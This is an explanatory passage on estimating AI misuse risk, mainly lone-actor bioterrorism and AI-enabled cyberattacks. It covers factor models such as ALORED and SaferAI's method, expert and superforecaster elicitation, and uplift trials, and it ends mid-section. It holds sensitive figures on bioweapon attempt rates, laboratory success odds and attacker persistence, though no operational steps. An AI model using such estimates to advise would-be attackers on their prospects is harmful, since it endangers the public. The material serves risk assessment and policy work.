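# Estimating AI misuse risk by splitting threats into factors and eliciting forecasts from experts and superforecasters

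## The gap between testing an AI model and knowing the risk

AI misuse risk is the probability and size of the harm from people deliberately using an AI system to do damage. It covers a gang using a chatbot to write software for a bank theft, but not a chatbot mistakenly giving a patient bad medical advice. Several research groups now estimate this risk numerically. They split a threat into smaller questions, gather evidence on each, ask specialists and practised forecasters for probabilities, and combine the answers into an estimate with a stated range of uncertainty.

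Estimating misuse risk requires a separate method because AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. Before releasing a model, a company runs capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether the model can answer virology questions or find flaws in software. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks what such results imply about risk. For example, if a trial finds that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to synthesize a virus, a hard laboratory task, how much more likely is a major epidemic?

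The 10% in Righetti's example means ten percentage points. Righetti estimates that about 1% of graduates could do the task today, so the trial would show an elevenfold rise, from 1 in 100 to 11 in 100. In Righetti's model, the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and that estimate already assumes that the AI system is also good at planning attacks. The sevenfold figure cannot be calculated from the trial result alone, because it also depends on assumptions about everything the trial did not measure.

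### What a test leaves out

Volunteers in a laboratory trial attempt the task because someone asked them to, but almost nobody with the skill to make a dangerous virus ever tries. Righetti estimates that in the most skilled group, people with doctorates in laboratory biology, roughly one in three million would try in a given year. The volunteers also have a working laboratory and no need for secrecy. An attacker has to set up a laboratory, avoid police attention and keep going for months, and even then the virus may die out after its release.

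*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made a similar point about the early studies of chatbots and bioweapons. The larger studies had people plan an imaginary attack, and found no statistically significant difference between those who had a chatbot and the internet and those who had only the internet. The models tested are long out of date, so that result is no longer reliable, but the paper's objection to the studies' design is still relevant. Someone who intends to release a bioweapon needs materials, skills and equipment as well as information. A study of information alone therefore can't establish the chance of a completed attack, whatever it finds. OpenAI conceded this limitation in its own trial.

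Company policy has the same gap. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, a stated test result that they take to show that the model has removed or lowered a barrier to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these frameworks set limits on capabilities but not on risk. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) found few published accounts of how a cyber capability leads to harm. Without such an account, it is hard to tell whether a model that does badly on a hacking test is safe.

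In biology, even measuring the capability reliably is hard. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted experts who pointed to uncertain data and to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain in the lab and struggle to write down. Both make it difficult to set a credible baseline, let alone track change from it.

The trials try to measure uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with other available tools. If 10 novices in 100 finish a task with a search engine and 20 in 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is twofold. Risk need not rise by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This could happen if a quarter of the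 risk depends on the skill tested in the trial and three quarters comes from people who already have that skill. Multiplying the first quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but fivefold uplift would mean fivefold risk only if all of the risk depended on that one skill.

### Risk as a product

To get from capability to risk, Murray and colleagues use a definition that is common in engineering:

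Risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm from each success

The formula applies to one threat scenario at a time. A threat scenario specifies a kind of actor, a means and a harm, such as a criminal gang using ransomware to extort money from a hospital. The analyst splits the scenario into quantities called factors, such as the number of gangs and the number of attacks each gang mounts in a year. Most risk models have more than three factors, and Righetti's has six.

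In an invented scenario, attackers make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 50,000 people. Multiplying these numbers gives 1,000 deaths a year, which analysts call expected deaths because it is an average over many years. Most years would have no deaths, and about once in fifty years 50,000 people would die.

It is also the baseline risk, the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. If an AI system raises the chance of success fourfold, to 1 in 250, expected deaths rise to 4,000 a year, and the marginal risk, which is the risk with the capability minus the baseline, is 3,000. If somebody instead makes an attempt only once in five years, the baseline is 10 deaths a year, the figure with AI is 40, and the marginal risk is 30. The AI system and its test result are the same in both cases. The marginal risk differs by a factor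 of a hundred only because the frequency of attempts differs, and no test of the model can measure that frequency.

The factors also compound. If the AI system in the busier scenario also attracts new attackers and doubles the attempts to 40 a year, expected deaths reach 8,000. Biosecurity experts whom Righetti interviewed similarly described the defences against bioterrorism as slices of Swiss cheese. No single defence stops every attempt, and losing two can do far more damage than losing either one alone.

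Comparisons of marginal risk need some care because researchers use different baselines. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents to assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline already includes any help that 2025 models could give. Other things equal, the same future model would show a smaller marginal risk against Halstead and Righetti's baseline.

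### Asking people for the numbers

An analyst could look up many of these numbers for common crimes. But there are few records of attacks with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, such as the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, and none of attacks with AI systems that do not exist yet. The method therefore relies on judgement and uses elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people. Murray and colleagues, for instance, ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two.

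Many of the questions call for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an event on the assumption that some other event or test result has occurred. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) reached several specified capabilities. The difference between the two numbers is roughly meant to show the effect of reaching them, but it is not quite a causal estimate, because a year in which models reach those capabilities may differ from other years in further ways. Defences might be better, for example, or more people might have had the idea of an attack, and forecasters may include those differences in their estimates without saying so.

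### Where the method comes from

Splitting a disaster into factors is a practice from aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates its first full-scope use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission. Their team drew fault trees, diagrams that trace how small malfunctions combine into a large one, for a kind of accident that had never happened. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts what followed in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The study's executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disavowed the summary in 1979, two months before the accident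 at Three Mile Island. That accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important routes to a meltdown, so its account of how reactors fail held up much better than its confidence that they would rarely do so.

The US government then tried the approach on terrorism. A 2004 presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security finished the first, which ranked 28 agents using probabilities from dozens of weapons experts. A National Research Council committee judged it unsuitable for managing risk. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008), written by members of that committee, objected that the model treated a terrorist's choice of target as a random event, like an earthquake, although terrorists look for weak spots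 and adapt. It also objected that multiplying small probabilities together made grave threats look negligible. That overstates the problem with the arithmetic, since an analyst can add up the probabilities of a tree's branches, and many small probabilities can have a large sum. The objection about adaptive attackers is sound, and it also applies to AI misuse, because a person refused by one model can try another.

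Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can break a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a reactor or a power grid. This is less of a problem for estimating misuse risk, because analysts break the attack into steps and consider the AI system only for its effect on particular ones.

The forecasting half of the method grew out of a contest launched in 2010 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five teams of scholars competed to predict political, social and economic events. According to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, participants faced about 100 questions a year and an independent evaluator scored their forecasts. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, as the Association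 for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports. It placed the top 2% from the first year in teams of their own. "Superforecaster" now means a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Forecasters earned those records on questions that could be scored soon afterwards. Righetti cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that the past offers little check on predictions of events as rare as bioterrorism.

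Three organisations have done much of the work of adapting these methods to AI misuse. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, published Righetti's bioterrorism model and the report on computer worms. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the epidemic study and helped run the surveys for the two GovAI reports. SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues work, wrote a general method and applied it to hacking in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

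In SaferAI's method, the analyst chooses threat scenarios and splits each into factors that an expert could plausibly estimate. The analyst then uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to set a baseline value for each factor, assuming no use of AI. Next, the analyst picks key risk indicators for particular factors, which are measurable results such as benchmark scores, and asks experts what value each factor would take if a model could do tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor from its range and multiplying the values together. The output is a spread of possible annual harm. Murray and colleagues hope this will support claims that a regulator could use, for example that a model above a certain score makes it 90% likely that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

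## Choosing a threat scenario and splitting it into factors

"Bioterrorism" is too broad a category to estimate as a single risk. It includes attacks by a state with a weapons programme, a sect with its own laboratory, and a scientist acting alone, and the same AI system might help one of them a lot and another hardly at all. An analyst therefore starts by specifying who attacks, by what means, and how much harm the attack must cause to count.

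In the scenario Righetti chose, the actor is what the terrorism literature calls a "lone wolf", meaning one person, or a group of at most five, who wants to cause harm and takes no direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, fits this definition, but Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, does not, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. The means is a contagious virus that the attackers make themselves and release on purpose, which excludes theft, laboratory accidents and blackmail. The harm is an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths beyond the number normally expected) within three years. The 2009 swine flu pandemic passed that threshold, while the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, fell far below it.

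Few other biological attacks could kill as many people as an epidemic. From 1970 to 2019, biological terrorism killed nine people. Righetti estimates that smaller attacks would have to happen more than ten times a year, and kill more than 100 people each time, to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that kills 300,000 people, a rise of half a percentage point in its annual probability would add more than 1,000 expected deaths a year. The scenario involves lone attackers because they are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI could improve their chances the most. A state that can already make a virus gains little from a chatbot's help.

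The narrow scope makes the result a partial estimate. It excludes states, larger groups and attacks with fewer than 10,000 deaths, and an AI system good enough to help a lone attacker would probably help some of those too. Righetti therefore suggests treating the figure as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a system. But the figure could exceed the true total if it is much too high for lone attackers, for example because Righetti greatly overestimated how many people would try.

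Differences in scope also limit comparison between studies. Righetti's baseline annual risk is 0.15% for lone attackers causing 10,000 deaths, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave 0.3% for human-caused epidemics in general causing 100,000 deaths. Each question includes events that the other leaves out, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the risk from larger groups.

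### The six factors of the ALORED model

Righetti names the model ALORED, after its six factors:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Factor | What it measures | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| A, actors | The number of people with a given level of education who could pay for the equipment | Nothing |
| L, laboratory success | The share of them who could make a known virus | A working laboratory, no police interference, and as much effort as such a person would put in |
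| O, operational success | The share who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as staying undetected | Success in the laboratory |
| R, radicalization | The share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying, with the aim of causing an epidemic | The ability to succeed |
| E, escalation | The chance that the attack kills at least 10,000 people | A successful release |
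| D, deaths | The average number of deaths | An epidemic that has already killed 10,000 |

The first five factors multiply to the annual chance of an epidemic, and D converts that chance into expected deaths.

Each factor has to be estimated assuming the earlier ones hold, or the product will be wrong. Suppose that of 100 people, 10 could make a virus and 20 could run a secret project for months. People who manage difficult laboratory work tend to be unusually able and persistent, so perhaps 6 of the 10 could do both. Multiplying the two general rates treats the abilities as unrelated and gives only 2. Several experts and superforecasters raised this problem with a draft of the model, and Righetti responded by setting O higher than the evidence on ordinary people suggested. The size of this adjustment is a judgement, and it would be small if success in the laboratory were mostly luck.

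L also depends on how soon people give up. To estimate L, Righetti asks what share of would-be attackers would stop after three months, six months, a year and so on, multiplies each share by the chance of success after that much work, and adds the results. If half gave up after three months with a 1% chance of success and half lasted a year with a 9% chance, L would be 5%. Because most people give up early, an AI system that helped only those willing to work for a year would add little to the risk. To add much more, it would have to make success likely within the three to six months a typical novice might last.

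Righetti estimates A, L, O and R separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. He divides people by education rather than by wealth or readiness to act because most of the debate among specialists is about expertise, and because governments keep counts of degrees.

Dividing people into groups can also make the estimate more accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 experts, of whom 20% could succeed and 1 in 1,000 would try, and 100,000 novices, of whom 1% could succeed and 1 in 10,000 would try. The experts contribute 0.2 capable attackers a year and the novices 0.1, for a total of 0.3. An analyst who pooled everybody and multiplied the average skill by the average willingness would get 0.13, less than half the right answer, because this calculation ignores that the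 skilled people are also more willing. Righetti expects biologists with doctorates to be more willing because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and have better odds of success. The same error can remain within a group if, for example, the most able graduates are also the most likely to try.

### SaferAI's six steps and four factors

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI wanted a procedure that would work for many threats, whereas Righetti had modeled only one. Their procedure has six steps, from choosing scenarios to the final simulation. The first two correspond to Righetti's defining the lone-wolf scenario and the ALORED factors.

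To choose scenarios, Murray and colleagues make a grid of actors, targets and types of attack. For cyberattacks, the actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from official lists of critical infrastructure. The full grid has 560 combinations. The team removes the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favours those with a historical record. It then looks for scenarios in which AI could make attacks more effective, increase their number or make a new kind possible.

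This procedure considers more threats than Righetti's single scenario, but it favours familiar ones. Murray and colleagues admit this bias and argue that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is weaker if AI systems change a lot within a year. The procedure also doesn't estimate total risk. The team found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so it gave up breadth for detail.

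Murray and colleagues then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. ALORED estimates much the same product but splits it into different factors. Righetti's A and R together give the number of attackers; L, O and E are steps that have to succeed; and D is the damage. Righetti starts with everyone who could attempt an attack and estimates how few would, because there is almost no record of anyone trying. For ransomware, an analyst can start with the existing gangs.

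Only SaferAI has a factor for attempts per attacker. A gang can attack many companies in a year, while someone trying to make a biological virus may spend months on a single plot. Separating this factor from the number of attackers is useful because AI could raise the number of attackers by drawing in new criminals, or raise the attempts per attacker by letting existing criminals work faster.

### When to stop splitting

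An analyst could keep splitting factors almost indefinitely. "Would the gang get into the hospital's network?" could become one question about deceiving staff and another about software flaws, and the analyst could then split each of those. Narrow questions are easier to answer because the expert has less to consider at once. The answers also show where attacks usually fail, and so where an AI system's help or a new safeguard would matter most. Capability evaluations test narrow skills too, so they are easier to match to narrow factors.

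But splitting a step means listing the ways it could happen, and the list will be incomplete. Suppose an analyst lists two ways into a network, with independent 20% and 10% chances of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. If there is a third independent way in with a 15% chance, the true figure is 39%. An expert asked only whether the gang would get in might have allowed for the third route without being able to name it. Analysts often add a "leak" term for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, which lowers their estimates.

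Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions. If one imagines a quick, noisy break-in and another a slow, quiet one, the product of their answers may correspond to an attack that nobody would carry out.

Errors in the factors also compound when the factors are multiplied. For example, there might be six factors, each with a 90% credible interval that runs from one third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the product extends by a factor of 3^√6, or about 15, in each direction. If all six estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3^6, or 729. Splitting the threat into factors improves the estimate only if a direct guess at the total would have been less accurate than the product.

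Modeling a threat this way also takes a lot of expert time. A SaferAI model can have tens of factors, and the experts estimate most of them at about five levels of AI capability. One model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the threat.

Murray and colleagues use five rules to decide how far to go:

- Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the model represents each way in which AI might affect it.
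- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out anything the attack could succeed without.
- Leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the ways it could fail. Otherwise the model counts the same obstacle twice and the estimate comes out too low.
- Stop when choosing the parts would add more error than letting experts consider every route together.

The last rule usually applies when there are data on how often something happens but not on how it happens. If records show how often gangs get into hospital networks but contain little about their methods, it is better to ask one question about getting in than five about the methods.

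### Asking for the total instead

One critic of SaferAI's cyber models proposes splitting the risk into far fewer factors, by describing the AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them to estimate the annual damage directly. The experts could then use everything they know about the system, including things that no benchmark measures. They could also allow for reactions that a chain of multiplied factors leaves out, such as many more criminals taking up a type of attack that becomes very profitable, or companies spending more on defence as losses mount. The critic would still have experts explain their reasoning, and would use answers to narrow questions as evidence for the final judgement.

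SaferAI's modellers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier and agreed on them more readily. They cite three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as evidence that finer questions produce better estimates, though they acknowledge that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. They also argue that a total alone does not show which factors drive the risk, and that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. But on the main point at issue, they concede that they do not know whether the gain from easier questions remains after the estimates are multiplied together.

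The critic is right that agreement on the narrow questions proves little. If experts agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the factors combine, and the organiser's formula hides that disagreement. The modellers reply that people may disagree about a total because they understood the question differently. Asking experts for both the factors and the total would help to separate these two explanations. SaferAI would like to do this and use the totals to correct its models, but has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

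The objection about reactions is partly right, but weaker than it first seems. SaferAI asks experts how many attackers there would be if an AI system of a given ability existed, so their estimates can include criminals whom the system would attract. But the simulation then draws the factors independently. Suppose attempts could be 10 or 90 a year and the chance of success 1% or 9%, with each value equally likely. Independent draws give an average of 2.5 successful attacks a year. If easier attacks are also attempted more often, so that 90 attempts always go with a 9% chance of success, the average is 4.1. If defenders respond to losses by improving their defences, that would lower the average.

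Righetti's review of the ALORED model comes closest to a test of the two approaches. Six subject experts and five superforecasters gave a range for each factor, saw what the model calculated from their answers, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from the calculation. Several estimates did differ, but overall the model remained a good approximation to the reviewers' views. This is only weak support for splitting, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft and had just seen the product of their own numbers, so they did not estimate the total independently. A better experiment would ask one group to estimate the factors and another to estimate the total, on a subject such as cybercrime losses where the actual figure eventually becomes known.

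The review also found a problem with direct estimates. For an AI system that could coach people in laboratory work and planning, experts' median overall estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Such a system would make epidemics more likely without making them deadlier, so expected deaths should have roughly tripled too. The two medians can come from different people, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that any individual was inconsistent, but multiplying each person's factors would have ruled out such inconsistency.

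Narrow estimates are also easier to check. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review a model containing twelve probabilities, after secretly altering three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but a change to the overall risk estimate would probably be harder to spot reliably.

The factors are therefore indispensable for deciding which safeguard to strengthen. But there is no good evidence that multiplying them estimates the total risk better than asking forecasters for it directly. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to look for a route or a reaction that the risk model leaves out. The two methods can also be combined. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent splits a question into up to five subquestions,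 other forecasters answer them without knowing the main question, and the agent then forecasts the main question directly with those answers as evidence. No formula ties the final forecast to the subquestions, so it can allow for things they leave out.

### Choosing subquestions by how much they would change a forecast

If an analyst uses subquestions as evidence instead of multiplying their probabilities together, they need another way to choose them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes choosing the subquestions whose answers would shift the main forecast most. A conditional tree is a diagram of events, each marked with how much it would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. The events need not be causes of the outcome or steps towards it. For instance, a tree about bioterrorism could include the result of a laboratory trial, even though no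 attack depends on the trial taking place.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a question much broader than misuse, whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named earlier events that would substantially change it, and gave the new probability if each event happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if the event did or did not happen.

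McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects an answer to change the main forecast. For a simplified version of the measure, suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. An event with a 50% chance of happening would move the forecast to 15% if it happened and 5% if it did not, so the expected change is five percentage points. A more alarming event can make a worse subquestion if it is very unlikely. For example, an event with a 1% chance of happening might raise the forecast to 60%, but the forecast would barely change if it did not happen, so the expected change is only about one point.

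Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The later questions, for 2050 to 2070, were eleven times as informative on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours the interview method, because nobody had picked the platform questions for how informative they were about extinction. There were also few forecasters, and they made some of their judgements in under a minute. Even the best question in the comparison would have reduced their uncertainty about extinction by only about 6%. The study shows that popularity is a poor guide to which subquestions matter, but finding better ones took more than 20 interviews.

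Language models could reduce the work of this search, but the results so far are mixed. *CruxBench* (2026) tested models on 293 forecasting questions by asking them to name future events that would move a prediction market's price. More capable models did better, and the weaker ones did no better than chance. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which factual questions would divide their own forecasts, then generated many forecasts to check. For one basketball game, a model picked free throws, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Across the games and events, the predicted questions matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle would have.

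Most of the models in that experiment were small, so stronger ones may do better. Reber and colleagues did not test whether human experts have the same blind spot. If they do, asking them to list the important factors is a poor way to begin. It would be better to have several experts write complete forecasts, with reasons, and then build the subquestions from the points where they disagree.

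## Finding evidence for each factor

After splitting a threat into factors, an analyst has to put a number on each one, and evidence is much easier to find for some than for others. For example, governments publish yearly counts of science graduates, but nobody has a count of the people who would start an epidemic if they could. Righetti grades the evidence for the ALORED factors as high for the number of actors (A) and the deaths in an epidemic (D), medium for operational success (O), and low for laboratory success (L), radicalization (R) and escalation (E). Because the model multiplies the six factors, a precise figure for A does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from R.

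### From head counts to guesses

Population data are the strongest evidence, and they mainly inform A. About 435,000 people a year earn a STEM bachelor's degree in the United States. Righetti multiplies that by 25 for the graduating classes still of working age, by 0.6 for the share who could pay for the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the rest of the world. The product is about 23 million, and he uses 20 million, with a 90% credible interval of 10 to 40 million. Only the 435,000 is a real count, so even the best-supported factor could plausibly be half or double his estimate.

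Records of past attempts are the next best evidence. They can inform estimates of O, R and how long attackers persist. One database lists 581 attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. But narrowing the records to relevant cases leaves a small sample. Only 48 of the attempts involved individuals seeking biological agents, and 10 of those (21%) succeeded. Recorded success rates are also probably too high, because failed attempts are less likely to become public.

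Where there are no close cases, an analyst can use a reference class, which is a set of past events similar enough to supply a starting frequency. Natural epidemics are a good reference class for D because a virus spreads in much the same way however the outbreak began, but the average death toll depends heavily on the worst epidemics. Most of the estimates that Righetti compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

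Other reference classes are much looser. For O, Righetti considers plots to assassinate US presidents, of which 2 in 32 injured the target (6%), and famous heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded (78%). He treats these as lower and upper bounds, which leaves a wide range. For L, he borrows the error rate of surgeons. If an expert has a 3% chance of failing each of the 14 difficult steps in a laboratory procedure, the chance of completing them all is 0.97^14, or 65%. Similar calculations for novices gave answers as low as 0.02%. Righetti uses these figures only as a rough check.

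An uplift trial gives more direct evidence about L, and a trial of attack planning can inform O. Trials rank lower here because there are so few of them and each tests particular AI models, which may be out of date by the time the results appear. Righetti knew of no public study of how well non-experts do laboratory work, and the research organisation Active Site did not publish its trial with novices until 2026. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI models, are cheaper and quicker to repeat. But a benchmark usually tests the model without a human user, so someone still has to judge what a score means for an attacker's chances.

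Estimates for some factors rest almost entirely on judgement. In earlier work, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success in the laboratory, while answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply about 11% for biologists with doctorates. Righetti chose 20%. The evidence for E is even weaker, because he found no public estimate and the survey respondents split into two groups over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. He gave their answers little weight and relied heavily on private interviews, whose details he withheld because they might help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means readers cannot check his figure of 20% for E.

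### How many people would try

R is the share of people who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti measures it in attempts per million person-years. One person-year is one person over one year, so 20 million graduates make up 600 million person-years in three decades. He compares four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | How Righetti uses it |
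|---|---|---|
| People who sought CBRN weapons | About 0.01 | Estimate for graduates |
| Violent events such as assassination plots | About 0.1 | Estimate for people in general |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey answers | 0.01 to 100 for graduates, 1 to 100 for biologists with doctorates | Upper bound |

The first figure starts from 13 recorded cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education is on record had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years is about 0.01 per million person-years. This figure is too high if many of these people never wanted a contagious agent, as might be the case, but it also misses plots that never became public. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel. Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped him with the case studies, instead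 judged which groups would have tried to start an epidemic if modern biology had made it feasible. She estimated about 2.5 cases since 1970, or roughly 0.002 per million person-years.

For the second figure, Righetti looked at several kinds of rare violence. Airline pilots have tried to crash their own planes about 0.3 times per million pilot-years, and mass shootings in the United States occur about 0.08 times per million adults a year. He thinks attempts at epidemic terrorism are probably more than ten times rarer than either, but he suspects many go unrecorded. He therefore uses the frequency of plots against US presidents, which he gives as about 0.1. There have been 32 such plots since the Second World War.

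That figure appears to be a mistake. The main text divides the 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but an average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years gives nearly 14 billion person-years. Righetti's appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, which is more than thirty times lower than the rate in the main text. The main text seems to have used the person-years for a single plot as the total for all 32.

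Righetti's estimate from beliefs is the product of several guesses. He puts the share of American adults whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, such as a wish for human extinction, at 0.05% to 0.5%, based partly on comparing the sizes of online communities with those of mainstream movements that pollsters have measured. He then assumes that at least 2% to 8% of these people hold a violent version of the belief, that between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 of those act on it in a given year, and that 10% to 50% of the acts would be attempts to cause an epidemic. The middle of the resulting range is one American attempt every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million person-years. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because he considered only three ideologies, and some attackers have none.

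He was right to distrust the highest survey answers. A rate of 100 per million among 20 million graduates would mean 2,000 people a year spending at least a month on an epidemic weapon. It is hard to believe that so many would leave almost no trace. Some respondents may have misread the question or struggled to think about rates this small.

Righetti gives the reference classes more weight than the survey. He uses 0.03 per million for graduates, 0.3 for biologists with doctorates and 0.01 for everyone else. The intervals for the first two groups each span a factor of a hundred. He gives no formula, but 0.03 is about halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. Using 0.0025 for assassination plots instead of 0.1 would move the halfway point to 0.005. In the appendix, Righetti averages the rates from past incidents and from beliefs, and concludes that about one person in a billion would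 make a serious attempt each year. That is 0.001 per million, a thirtieth of his model's value for graduates, and he does not explain the difference.

The choice strongly affects the final estimate, which is proportional to R. If the rate were thirty times lower in every group, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would fall from 0.15% to 0.005%.

The best argument for the higher value is that the public record misses most plots. Local police in the United States don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent, and a person who quietly gives up may never be noticed. For one well-known poison, public incidents in the United States suggest about 0.3 attempts a year, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was above ten. If epidemic plots went unrecorded to the same extent, a rate of 0.03 would be about right. But a poison that people have often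 tried to make probably attracts many more casual attempts than a contagious virus does, so the same ratio may not apply.

A long-run average can also mislead because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. One widely reported attempt to start an epidemic could inspire others, and the rate of attempts might stay high for several years. COVID-19 could have had a similar effect. It does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda, but lone attackers may react differently.

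Intent also depends on ability, which is why the rate is higher for biologists with doctorates. An AI system could therefore raise R just by making success look more likely, without persuading anyone. Righetti doubles the graduates' rate to 0.06 in his scenario with a capable AI system. That doubling is a judgement, though intelligence agencies may have better evidence on R than anyone outside government.

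### How long they would keep trying

A month of effort is enough to count towards R but seldom enough to make a virus. Righetti therefore also estimates perseverance, which affects the result through L. Under his rule, about half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. If everyone puts in one month, the share still working after *t* months is 1/*t*. Of 100 people, about 33 would last three months, 17 six months and 8 a year.

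The rule roughly fits several kinds of evidence. Of the 13 CBRN plots Hadshar examined, 46% lasted at least three months and 23% at least a year. In 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, the shares were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely appear in case studies. Righetti also checked the rule against dieters and people who make New Year's resolutions, who give up more slowly than he estimates attackers do but have much easier tasks. His credible interval for the share lasting a year is 2% to 30%.

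The survey supplies the other half of the calculation. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months in the laboratory, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Suppose nobody succeeds in under three months. Of the original 100 people, 16 stop between three and six months, 9 stop between six months and a year, and 8 go on for longer. The expected number of successes is

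(16 × 0.8%) + (9 × 3.5%) + (8 × 7%) ≈ 1

This matches Righetti's estimate of 1% for L. More than half of the successes come from the 8 people who last a year.

An AI system that doubled the chances of those 8 people and helped nobody else would raise L to only about 1.6%. If it instead let people do in three months what now takes a year, all 33 who last three months would have at least a 7% chance, and L would rise to at least 2.3%. L stays low even with this fourfold speed-up because two thirds of the attackers have given up by the third month.

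### Turning a test result into a value

Righetti links AI capabilities to his model through three capability thresholds:

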